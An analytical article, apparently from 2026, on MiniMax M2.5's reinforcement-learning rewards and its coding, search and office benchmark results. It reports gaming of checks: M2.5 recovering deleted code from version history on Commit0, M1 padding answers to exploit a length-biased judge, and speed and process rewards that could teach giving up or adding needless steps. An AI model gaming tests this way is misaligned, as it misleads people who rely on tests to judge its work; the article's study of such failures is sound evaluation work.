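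The May report defines reward-to-go with a discount factor *γ*, which makes later rewards count for less, but leaves *γ* out of the formula for the advantage. The two formulas agree only if *γ* is 1. With a *γ* of 0.99, the first step of a 70-step repair would get half as much credit for the final result as the last step. MiniMax doesn't give values for *γ*, *α* or *β*, or explain how it calculates the baseline. The average reward of the group's attempts would be a natural choice, since the objective already uses several attempts at each task.

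### Two correct repairs

The speed reward is the most unusual part of the design, and Raschka mentions it among the choices that make the M2 report revealing. It is a function of

*T*(completion) / *T*(baseline)

that falls as the ratio rises. *T*(completion) is how long the attempt took by the clock, and *T*(baseline) is a reference time. Clock time includes waiting for tools and for any other agents that the model calls on, so the model can gain by running independent tools at the same time.

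Suppose two attempts both repair the basket correctly. In each, the model spends 120 seconds writing and uses three tools: a test run of 60 seconds, a log search of 40 and a build of 80. The first attempt runs the tools one after another and takes 300 seconds. The second runs them together, so it waits only for the build and takes 200. For illustration, this example uses a reference time of 250 seconds, a speed reward of 1 minus the time ratio, and a *β* of 0.5, because MiniMax publishes none of these.

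| Attempt | Time ratio | Speed reward | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool after another | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Tools in parallel | 0.8 | +0.2 | 1.1 | +0.1 |

The baseline here is 1.0, the average of the two totals. With the task reward alone, both attempts would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The speed reward lets the model learn even from tasks it can already do, but it also gives a correct repair a negative advantage because it was slow.

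### What the rewards could teach by mistake

If a third attempt gives up after 50 seconds and fails, its speed reward is 0.8. With a *β* of 0.5, its total is 0.4, well below both correct repairs. But with a *β* of 2, the failure would get 1.6, the parallel repair 1.4 and the slow repair 0.6, so the model would learn to give up quickly.

A small *β* removes that problem only when some attempts succeed. If every attempt at a hard task fails, they all get the same task reward, and training can favor the faster ones. With a *β* of 0.5, a failure after 50 seconds gets 0.4 and a failure after 300 seconds gets −0.1. The model then learns to spend less time on the tasks where it might need more. MiniMax could avoid this by giving the speed reward only to successful attempts. Its formula adds the rewards together, though the unpublished speed function might contain such a condition.

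Clock time can mislead in other ways. A model can save time by skipping a test run that would have caught a mistake, and the reward won't reflect the mistake unless the final tests catch it. Two tools that run at the same time may interfere with each other, for example if both write to the same file. A busy server can also make a good attempt look slow.

The process reward could lead the model to add unnecessary steps. If every well-structured step earns 0.01, an attempt with 70 such steps earns 0.7, while one with 20 earns 0.2. The speed reward would partly offset this. MiniMax doesn't say what judges whether reasoning is well structured. If a model does this, it might reward headings and confident summaries instead of careful reasoning.

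MiniMax had already run into this kind of problem with M1. For tasks such as creative writing, a judging model compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1. The judge gave longer answers higher scores whether or not they were better, so M1 could raise its reward by padding. MiniMax trained the judge on more varied answers and on examples designed to fool it, but this often failed once reinforcement learning began. MiniMax then monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the judge as soon as answers grew longer without getting better.

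This approach is sensible because MiniMax looks for the problem while the model is learning to exploit it. But it only works for a bias that MiniMax already knows to measure, and an unjustified air of authority is harder to measure than length.

MiniMax says that in building data for the M2 series, it examines unusual cases that its verifiers for reasoning problems might misjudge, and compares several models' answers to find wrong reference answers. For office work that a program can't check, it says it compares pairs of attempts on both the finished product and the steps that led to it. These measures should make the rewards more accurate, but they don't detect a model that has found a new way to evade them.

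The May report describes monitoring for reward hacking only in role-play, where the rewards come partly from users' reactions. There MiniMax tracks **entropy**, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens. A sharp fall can mean that the model has settled on a trick, but entropy also falls during normal training. Khatri and colleagues also found that two runs with nearly the same entropy could produce models that performed very differently.

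MiniMax doesn't report how often M2.5 passed a coding task's tests without properly solving the task, or how the company looked for such cases. A faulty repair can earn a reward if the tests are incomplete, and the speed reward may add a bonus if the repair was quick.

### All the subjects at once

According to the May report, every stage of training mixes tasks from four domains: reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general questions.

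MiniMax mixes the tasks to protect earlier skills, which are at risk because all the tasks share the same weights. An update that helps the model repair the shop's code may also make its chemistry answers worse. If training includes only code, nothing corrects the damage, and training on chemistry afterwards may undo some of the progress on code. When training includes both, worse chemistry answers soon lower the rewards, and later updates can correct the problem.

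Early stages of training contain more reasoning and general questions, and later stages contain more coding and agent tasks. MiniMax also raises the difficulty and lengthens the context, at a different pace for each domain. M1's training had followed a stricter order, starting with only reasoning tasks that a program could check and gradually adding general ones.

MiniMax hasn't published a comparison of mixed training with training on one domain after another. Khatri and colleagues offer some support for mixing. Their model had an estimated ceiling of 61.0% on mathematics when it trained on mathematics alone and 59.5% when it trained on mathematics and code together, a difference within their margin of error. So adding code did little or no harm to mathematics performance. But mathematics and code are similar subjects with clear right answers, and a mix that includes office work and conversation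 could behave differently. Mixing also doesn't prevent every loss, since M2.7 scored lower than M2.5 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

For M4, MiniMax kept CISPO but switched to training specialist models in 28 domains and then merging them. A single mixed run may have become hard to manage with so many kinds of task. The switch may also have been for convenience, because separate teams can train specialists at the same time and on different chips.

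## Coding results and what they measure

M2.5's best-known score is 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark much like the tasks it was trained on. M2.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on that benchmark but was clearly behind it on longer and less familiar tasks.

### 500 problems from twelve Python projects

For each problem in SWE-bench, the model gets a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. It has to produce a **patch**, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests used to grade it. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one existing test scores the same as no patch.

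Many problems in the original 2023 set were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected good fixes. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. It published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

The 500 problems come from only twelve projects, all in Python. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 231 problems from Django, a framework for building websites, and 75 from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Together these make up 61% of the set, while Flask, a small web framework, supplies one problem. A high score is therefore good evidence of how a model performs on well-tested Python libraries, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform on, say, an old accounting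 system in Java.

### How MiniMax got 80.2%

MiniMax averaged four runs in Claude Code to get the 80.2%, or 401 of 500 problems. It ran them on its own infrastructure and replaced the default system prompt (the standing instructions) with its own. Aigazine gives Opus 4.6's published score as 80.8%, or 404 problems.

Replacing Claude Code's default prompt is legitimate, but it lets a company tailor the instructions to its model. The 80.2% is therefore probably closer to M2.5's best performance than to what a customer would get with an unmodified copy of Claude Code. MiniMax kept the default prompts for its runs with Droid and OpenCode.

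In February 2026 the SWE-bench maintainers independently tested current models with mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold in which the model works through a command line, and gave every model the same prompt. M2.5 scored 75.8%, the result Hugging Face displays beside the model.

| Scaffold | Run by | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, prompt replaced | MiniMax | 80.2% | not given | not given |
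| Droid | MiniMax | 79.7% | 78.9% | not given |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 76.1% | 75.9% | not given |
| mini-swe-agent | SWE-bench | 75.8% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

The scaffold affects these scores more than the choice between M2.5 and Opus 4.6 does. M2.5 solves 18 fewer problems in OpenCode than in Droid, and Opus 4.6 solves 15 fewer, while the two models are never more than four problems apart in the same scaffold. Comparing M2.5's 80.2% with another model's score from a weaker scaffold would therefore be misleading. The 75.8% does not prove that MiniMax exaggerated, since Opus 4.6 also scored about five points less in mini-swe-agent than in its maker's published result.

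The maintainers' run is the best evidence for MiniMax's claim of parity, because MiniMax didn't choose the set-up. M2.5 tied for second place with Gemini 3 Flash, behind Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8%. However, the chart that Willison reproduces labels M2.5's run "high reasoning" but not Opus 4.6's, so Opus 4.6 may have run at a lower setting. The test also didn't include GPT-5.3-Codex, which Willison considered OpenAI's best coding model.

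### What a gap of less than one point means

M2.5's lead over Opus 4.6 comes to four problems in Droid and only one in each of the other two scaffolds.

Both models attempt the same problems, so the gap between their scores depends only on the problems that one solves and the other doesn't. If there are 50 such problems, a four-problem lead means that M2.5 solved 27 of them and Opus 4.6 solved 23. Fifty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about two times in three. The split would have to be at least 33 to 17, a gap of 16 problems or 3.2 points, before chance would produce one that uneven less than one time in twenty.

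The figure of 50 is an assumption, and more disagreement between the models would raise the threshold. At 50, even M2.5's three-point lead over GPT-5.2 falls just short of it. Averaging several runs reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from which 500 problems are in the set.

### Fourth place on the OpenHands Index

OpenHands, the company behind an open coding scaffold of the same name, published its own results the day M2.5 launched. Its index averages five tests: SWE-bench Verified for repairing bugs, Commit0 for writing software from scratch, SWE-bench Multimodal for web interfaces, SWT-Bench for writing tests that reproduce bugs, and GAIA for gathering information. M2.5 came fourth, behind Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, and cost about a thirteenth as much as Opus. OpenHands called it the first open model to beat Claude Sonnet in its recent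 tests.

MiniMax had given OpenHands early access and was offering the model free to its users for a limited time, so the reviewer was not entirely independent. But the review also reports that M2.5 once pushed code to the wrong branch and, in the information-gathering test, sometimes lost points by not putting its answer between the required tags.

The reviewer was most impressed by M2.5's work on new applications, where smaller models had struggled. Eight days later, the test behind that praise turned out to be broken.

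### Copying the answer from the project's history

Commit0 tests whether a model can rebuild a real software library after most of its code has been removed. OpenHands had copied each project with its full version history, so a model could find the deleted code there and copy it back.

Neubig (2026) reported on 20 February, in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, that Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University had found the flaw. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes their method. Their software splits trajectories into single actions, has a language model summarize each one, and places similar summaries close together on a map. A person then looks at the areas where one model appears far more often than the rest. One such cluster, from M2.5, consisted of searches through version history.

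OpenHands removed the history and ran the test again. All the scores are multiples of a sixteenth, so the test presumably has 16 projects, and the percentages translate into small whole numbers:

| Model | Before | After | Projects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% (10) | 50.0% (8) | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50.0% (8) | 18.8% (3) | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% (5) | 18.8% (3) | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 25.0% (4) | 12.5% (2) | 2 |
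| Kimi K2 Thinking | 18.8% (3) | 6.2% (1) | 2 |

M2.5 had evidently copied most of its successful solutions. The correction widened its gap behind GPT-5.2-Codex from two projects to five and left it level with DeepSeek-V3.2. If the five tests in the index count equally, the correction lowered M2.5's average by about 6 points and GPT-5.2-Codex's by 2.5. Neubig gives no new overall ranking, so M2.5's fourth place from launch day is best treated as out of date.

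Neubig blames the set-up rather than the model, which he still considers capable. He has a point, since reading a project's history is good practice in ordinary work and can help a programmer recover code deleted by accident. But the task here was to write the code, and M2.5 took the shortcut of recovering it from the history more often than any other model in the table. Anyone who relies on tests to check M2.5's work has reason to look at how it passed them.

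Automatic checks may not help much. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar history search from SWE-bench, it classified the search as routine and identified the problem only after they gave it the bug report.

SWE-bench Verified has had the same weakness. Some agents found the later fix in a project's history, and iQuest-Coder, another developer's model, got its first scores on outdated project copies that exposed these fixes. This doesn't show that M2.5 used such fixes in MiniMax's runs, but outsiders would need the trajectories to rule it out.

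### Where the parity ends

MiniMax's technical report compares M2.5 and Opus 4.6 on eight other tests of coding and machine-learning work:

| Test | Task | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-bench | Repairs in several languages | 51.3 | 50.3 | +1.0 |
| VIBE-Pro | Building complete apps | 54.2 | 55.6 | −1.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder repairs | 55.4 | 57.3 | −1.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Repairs in several languages | 74.1 | 77.8 | −3.7 |
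| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 51.7 | 65.4 | −13.7 |
| HyperTask | Apps with about 100 requirements each | 59.4 | 75.7 | −16.3 |
| NL2Repo | A whole repository from a description | 26.6 | 43.7 | −17.1 |
| MLE Bench Lite | Machine-learning competitions | 51.5 | 75.7 | −24.2 |

On repairs to existing code, M2.5 scores within four points of Opus 4.6, in Python and in other languages. M2.5 beats Opus 4.6 on one multilingual test, Multi-SWE-bench, where mlabonne noted that its 51.3 was the top score. It trails by a larger margin on the other, SWE-bench Multilingual.

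The gap between M2.5 and Opus 4.6 is wider on tasks that leave more decisions to the model. A bug report limits the work to one fault in a project that already has a structure. In NL2Repo the model has to choose the structure, keep dozens of decisions consistent and detect its own mistakes, and M2.5 gets about three fifths of Opus 4.6's score. In MLE Bench Lite the model has 24 hours to improve a machine-learning system, and its score is the share of competitions in which it earns a medal. With 22 competitions, the gap of 24 points is about five medals per run.

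VIBE-Pro is an exception to this pattern because it also requires complete apps but shows near parity. This may be partly because its verifier resembles the one used in M2.5's training. HyperTask, which has many detailed requirements for each app, shows a large gap. MiniMax created VIBE-Pro, HyperTask and NL2Repo, and published all three results, including the two unfavorable to its model.

The comparison is reasonably fair on the repair tests and NL2Repo, where both models ran in Claude Code with the default prompt replaced and MiniMax averaged four runs. The Terminal-Bench comparison is less certain. For its launch results, MiniMax ran the benchmark in Claude Code, corrected some tasks and reran attempts that ended in an empty reply. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* names a different scaffold, Terminus-2, and takes some competitors' scores from their makers' reports. Differences in set-up could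 explain a few of the 13.7 points, but probably not all.

### Flawed tests and remembered answers

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after MiniMax announced M2.5's score of 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

The first was that many tests reject correct work. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

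- In 49, the tests demand a particular way of writing the fix. One problem from the code checker Pylint can be passed only by a patch that contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions.
- In 26, the tests also check for something the description leaves out. One SymPy problem describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.
- The other 7 have various other faults.

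A model that solved all the problems except these 82 would score 83.6%. M2.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored within four points of that. This left the benchmark little room to separate strong models, so even models of somewhat different ability could be expected to get nearly equal scores.

OpenAI's second reason was **contamination**, meaning that a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. The twelve projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models over as many as 15 turns and test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a Django problem from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from an Astropy fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from the problem's identification number.

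Contamination can also help a model pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a note that a later version of Django might have added it.

OpenAI didn't test M2.5, so there is no direct evidence of how much of the benchmark it memorized. It probably memorized some, since every model OpenAI tested had been trained on some of the problems. M2.5 also trained on tasks built from public GitHub projects. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists six steps for building those tasks, and none of them removes the projects in SWE-bench, though MiniMax may have removed them at another point. Contamination affects M2.5's rivals too, so it casts more doubt on how well a score of 80% measures coding ability than on which model is ahead.

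OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but the recommendation didn't last. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that test's tasks were also broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 flawed tasks out of 731, and five software developers found 249. One task description asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two. Some tests also accepted incomplete fixes.

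Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying solutions from version history. M2.5 had scored 55.4 on that test, less than two points below Opus 4.6. The copying makes this score weaker evidence that the two models are equally good at coding than it seemed in early 2026.

### Problems from the latest month

One way to avoid contamination is to use problems too new for any model to have seen. SWE-rebench (2026) collects recent problems from GitHub each month, gives most models the same simple scaffold and runs each of them five times. M2.5 took part in the rounds for January and February 2026. AI-Radar (2026) reported the January results:

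| Model | January, 48 problems | February, 57 problems | February, solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | 73.7% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 70.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | 63.2% |

M2.5 trailed Opus 4.6 by 12.1 points in January and 10.7 in February, or about six problems each time. A gap of that size could be luck in one month, but luck is a less likely explanation when it appears in two separate sets. Exact rankings are still unreliable because the sets are small. GLM-5 was close to M2.5 in January and close to Opus 4.6 in February. M2.7 scored slightly lower than M2.5 in February, although it scored higher on all of MiniMax's own coding tests.

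M2.5 trailed Opus 4.6 partly because it was less consistent and partly because it never solved as many of the problems. In February, M2.5 solved about 31 problems in an average run, and Opus 4.6 solved about 37. Over five runs, M2.5 solved 36 problems at least once and Opus 4.6 solved 40, which narrowed the gap from about six problems to four.

Most of M2.5's fall from 80.2% to 39.6% in the January results comes from harder problems and a different set-up, since Opus 4.6 also fell, from 80.8% to 51.7%. SWE-rebench itself made the February round easier by lifting an 80-step limit and, for some tasks, supplying the names of functions that the tests call. M2.5 still fell about 11 points further than Opus 4.6, and that difference needs explaining. Aigazine took the January results as proof of a stark gap between marketing and reality, which is unfair if it means the whole fall.

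The scaffold probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two models were level on SWE-bench Verified in another simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent. M2.5 may do better on the old projects than on new ones because it memorized fixes or was trained extensively on similar tasks. Or Opus 4.6 may have been better at programming all along, with scores on SWE-bench Verified too close to the benchmark's ceiling to show it. The second explanation also fits the wide gaps on NL2Repo and Terminal-Bench, but both could be true, and the published results can't separate them.

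M2.5 did better in a smaller test with new code, though the test compared it only with GLM-5, another open-weight model. For *MiniMax 2.5 vs. GLM-5 across 3 Coding Tasks*, Kilo, which makes a coding tool, wrote three TypeScript projects, one of them with eight planted bugs. M2.5 scored 88.5 out of 100 and GLM-5 scored 90.5. M2.5 followed instructions better, while GLM-5 produced better architecture and tests. Three tasks are too few to rank the models, but they show that M2.5 could do useful work on code it had never seen.

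### Coding tests in late 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Verified have since passed the level that OpenAI's audit would suggest. Morph's *Best Open-Source Coding Models in 2026* (2026) reports a score of 93.4% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, measured by the testing company Vals AI. If that run used all 500 problems, Kimi K3 solved about 467, including at least 49 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed. Some of those problems may be fairer than the reviewers thought. The model may also have guessed or memorized what the hidden tests required.

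Newer tests try to prevent this by using problems with no published solution. For DeepSWE, which replaced SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis' coding index, people write new tasks and tests for real projects. One task is to add a step size to how a small programming language selects parts of a list. DeepSWE's instructions are short, but *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that its solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as SWE-bench Pro's.

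DeepSWE also separates models that have similar scores on SWE-bench Pro. In MiniMax's tests on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7. On DeepSWE they scored 32% and 56%, according to the published results that entrpi reproduces in *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*. The reasoning settings weren't identical, but the increase in the gap from half a point to 24 points is a strong reason not to infer equal ability from equal scores on the older test.

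By the summer of 2026, the leading models were well ahead of those M2.5 was built to match. In July, Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of tasks in a single attempt on Senior SWE-Bench, a test from the data company Snorkel AI. This was a 40% improvement on Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI (2026) described MiniMax's M3, two releases newer than M2.5, as offering the previous generation's performance at low cost.

Private company code remains much harder. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) tests models on licensed codebases that aren't on the public internet, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems. The best result was 38.8%, from Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The test has only ten tasks, so a different selection could change that percentage a lot. But the tasks depend on a company's own rules and often involve several services at once,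 unlike most Django bug reports.

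## Results on search, tool use and office work

M2.5 was good at finding facts on the web, but MiniMax overstated its office skills at launch. Outside testers placed it well behind the best models at office work, and MiniMax's own later figures support their findings.

### BrowseComp and the discarded history

BrowseComp, a web-research test from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025). One question asks for a fictional character who sometimes talks to the audience, once got help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man, but the question contains no obvious search term. *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators failed to solve more than half of the questions despite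 two hours of effort. It also notes that people rarely ask such questions in ordinary use.

M2.5 scored 76.3%. MiniMax ran it in the WebExplorer scaffold, which has one tool for searching the web and another for opening a page and extracting information. Whenever the model had used more than 30% of its context window, the scaffold discarded the history and the model started again from the question.

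The model loses its history but gets another attempt at the question. Suppose that in each round a model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer, a 10% chance of giving a wrong one and a 50% chance of reaching the limit without answering. It would get 40% of the questions right with one round, 60% with two, 70% with three and 80% with no limit on rounds. Real gains would taper off sooner, because the questions left after the first round tend to be harder.

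The 76.3% therefore depends on both the model and the method. The method allows extra rounds, but these only help if the model keeps searching when it is unsure, since a wrong answer ends the attempt. M2.5 had also practised working with context management during its training on Forge. MiniMax hasn't published a score without the discarding or said how many restarts it allowed. A customer whose scaffold keeps the whole history may well get a lower score.

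This also means outsiders can't tell how much of M2.5's 32-point rise over the original M2 came from a better model. The gains in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* imply a score of 44.0 for M2, but that figure comes from M2's Hugging Face page and may reflect a different set-up.

M2.5 had probably also been trained on questions in the same style. Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked at MiniMax, developed the method that MiniMax used to obscure search questions for M2.1. Their prompt included three BrowseComp questions as examples to imitate. The resulting questions were much easier than BrowseComp's. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 67.1% of them correctly, compared with 12.2% on BrowseComp.

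### Filling in tables and working through web pages

Wide Search tests whether a model can collect many facts without missing any. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, that each require a complete table. One requires a list of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025 with its date, name, country, city and venue, which takes 533 rows. The individual facts are easy to find, but people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task.

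M2.5 scored 70.3, but MiniMax doesn't say what the number measures. The benchmark's strictest measure counts a table only if every cell is right. The best system that Wong and colleagues tested managed 5.1% on it, and people working alone managed 20%. A more lenient measure, the item-level F1 score, gives credit for individual cells:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's cells that are correct, and recall is the share of required cells that it filled in correctly. If a table needs 100 cells and the model fills in 80, of which 64 are correct, its precision is 80%, its recall is 64% and its F1 score is 71%. M2.5's 70.3 is almost certainly this kind of F1 score, since the systems tested in 2025 scored between 41 and 62 on that measure and people working alone scored 82. A table of that quality can save a researcher time, but somebody still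 has to check it for gaps and errors.

MiniMax built a third search test, RISE, because professional research often involves working through complicated web pages rather than just searching for them. It uses real questions from experts and adds a browser that the model can operate. MiniMax's announcement said that M2.5 "excels" at this kind of search, but the scores it published in May 2026 don't support that:

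| Test | M2.5 | M2.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 76.3 | 77.8 | 74.7 | 84.0 |
| Wide Search | 70.3 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 79.4 |
| RISE | 50.2 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 68.5 |

On BrowseComp, M2.5 came close to the leaders and roughly matched Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's cheaper model. The benchmark has 1,266 questions, so chance could explain a gap of a point or two, but hardly the 7.7 points by which M2.5 trailed Opus 4.6. On RISE, it trailed Opus 4.6 by 18.3 points. M2.5 may have been better at finding obscure facts than at operating complicated websites, though MiniMax hasn't published RISE's questions or said how many there are.

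MiniMax also reported that M2.5 needed about 20% fewer rounds than M2.1 across tasks that included these three tests. Digital Applied, a website that covered the launch, describes this as 20% fewer than competitors, which MiniMax didn't claim.

### Function calls over several turns

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests **function calling**, in which a model writes a structured request that names a function and supplies the values it needs, such as an order number. M2.5 scored 76.8% on the multi-turn part, where a user makes several requests in a row.

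Suppose a customer asks the online shop to cancel one item in an order and then put the refund on a gift card. The model can carry out the second request only if it keeps track of the first. The test runs the model's calls and then checks the state of the system, according to LLM Stats' *BFCL_v3_MultiTurn*. In this example, it would check that the item is gone and the right amount is on the card. Some tasks leave out a necessary function or detail, so the model has to detect the problem instead of guessing.

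Digital Applied lists Opus 4.6 at 63.3% and Gemini 3 Pro at 61%, so M2.5 had a large lead. But MiniMax reported only this part of the leaderboard. In version 4, the overall score has five components, whose weights EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, gives as follows:

| Part | Weight | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | Web search and memory |
| Multi-turn | 30% | A series of related requests |
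| Live | 10% | Single requests contributed by users |
| Non-live | 10% | Single requests written for the test |
| Hallucination | 10% | Making no call when no function fits |

M2.5's 76.8% on the multi-turn part contributes 23 points to its overall score. The remaining 70 points depend on results MiniMax didn't publish, so the total could be anywhere from 23 to 93.

MiniMax didn't choose the easiest part of the benchmark, though. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the paper describing the benchmark, reports that leading models do very well on single requests but still struggle with memory and long tasks. M2.5's result is good evidence that it could keep track of a series of requests. It is weaker evidence that M2.5 leads in tool use generally, because the model scored 38.3 against Opus 4.6's 47.2 on Toolathlon, which tests work with many different kinds of tools.

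### The 59.0% win rate

MiniMax's main evidence for its claim about office work was an average win rate of 59.0% on GDPval-MM, its own version of OpenAI's GDPval. The original test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to compare a model's work with a human expert's, without telling them which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

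GDPval-MM compares models with one another, so a 59.0% win rate doesn't mean that M2.5 beat professionals 59% of the time. MiniMax didn't name the opposing models. If there were four, M2.5 could have won only 40% of its comparisons with the strongest and still averaged 59% overall. MiniMax also doesn't explain how it counted ties. If a tie counts as half a win, M2.5 could have reached 59% by winning 50% of its comparisons and tying 18%.

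MiniMax used a language model as the judge but didn't name it. Such judges are fast and cheap, but their choices often differ from those of experts. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The five-point difference makes the grader look better than it is, because the measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%.

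A judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference biases the result. Patwardhan and colleagues' automatic grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when grading work by capable OpenAI models. They link this to earlier findings that models often favor their own responses. GDPval-MM could have the same problem if MiniMax used one of its own models as the judge.

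The judge in GDPval-MM also reads each model's complete trajectory and assesses how professional the process looks. This could catch a model that invents a figure and then formats it nicely, but it also lets the judge reward a confident plan or tidy commentary that doesn't improve the customer's spreadsheet. Reading more also makes it easier for the judge to recognize the model. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that even finished documents can reveal which model wrote them, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

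M2.5 may have had a further advantage on this test because MiniMax used similar comparisons to select some of its office training examples and may have trained the model on some of GDPval's own tasks.

### What Artificial Analysis found

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. It gives each model a command line and web access. A judge then compares the finished work in pairs without being shown which model produced each piece. In early 2026 the judge was Gemini 3 Pro, and a model could take up to 100 turns, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

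The results become **Elo ratings**, a system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. On the usual scale, model A's expected score against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. In its launch-week review of MiniMax M2.5, Artificial Analysis gave the model a rating of 1215, up from 1079 for M2.1. The new model should therefore score about 69% against the old one, which is a substantial improvement for seven weeks. It placed M2.5 third among open-weight models, behind GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

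By late March, M2.5's rating was 1203. Small shifts like this are normal, because the ratings depend on which other models have taken part. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives ratings for several rivals, from which M2.5's expected scores follow:

| Opponent | Rating | M2.5's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1667 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1606 | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1494 | 16% |
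| GPT-5.2 | 1462 | 18% |
| GLM-5 | 1406 | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1283 | 39% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 59.0% on GDPval-MM. On this scale, M2.5 would score 59% against a model rated about 1140, well below every opponent in the table. Either MiniMax chose mostly weaker opponents, or its scaffold and judge suited M2.5 better than Artificial Analysis's did, or both.

GDPval-AA relied on a single language model as judge, and any training on GDPval's public tasks would have helped M2.5 here too. But its result deserves more weight because Artificial Analysis had no stake in M2.5's success and named the models it compared with M2.5.

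### One result on two scales

In May, MiniMax published GDPval-AA scores of 35.0 for M2.5 and 55.0 for Opus 4.6. These appear to be the same Elo ratings on a different scale. They are not win rates or percentages of tasks completed.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a conversion formula for a later office test:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. For M2.5, the formula gives (1203 − 500)/2000, or 35%. It gives 55% for Opus 4.6, 50% for M2.7 and 58% for GPT-5.4. All four match MiniMax's figures after rounding, so Artificial Analysis very likely used the same formula for GDPval-AA.

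The conversion makes the gap between M2.5, at 35, and Opus 4.6, at 55, look smaller than it is. Those 20 points equal 400 Elo points, so M2.5 would win only about one comparison in eleven against Opus 4.6.

Later ratings use another scale, which Artificial Analysis reset in June 2026. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866. That score can't be directly compared with M2.5's 1215, because the two scales have different starting points.

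### Tasks from banks, consultancies and law firms

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a test from the recruitment company Mercor, grades models against fixed requirements rather than against each other. Professionals acted out 33 projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which produced an average of 166 files each, including emails, spreadsheets and slides. They then wrote 480 tasks that a model can solve only by using those files. One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, which requires the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a separate set of accounts.

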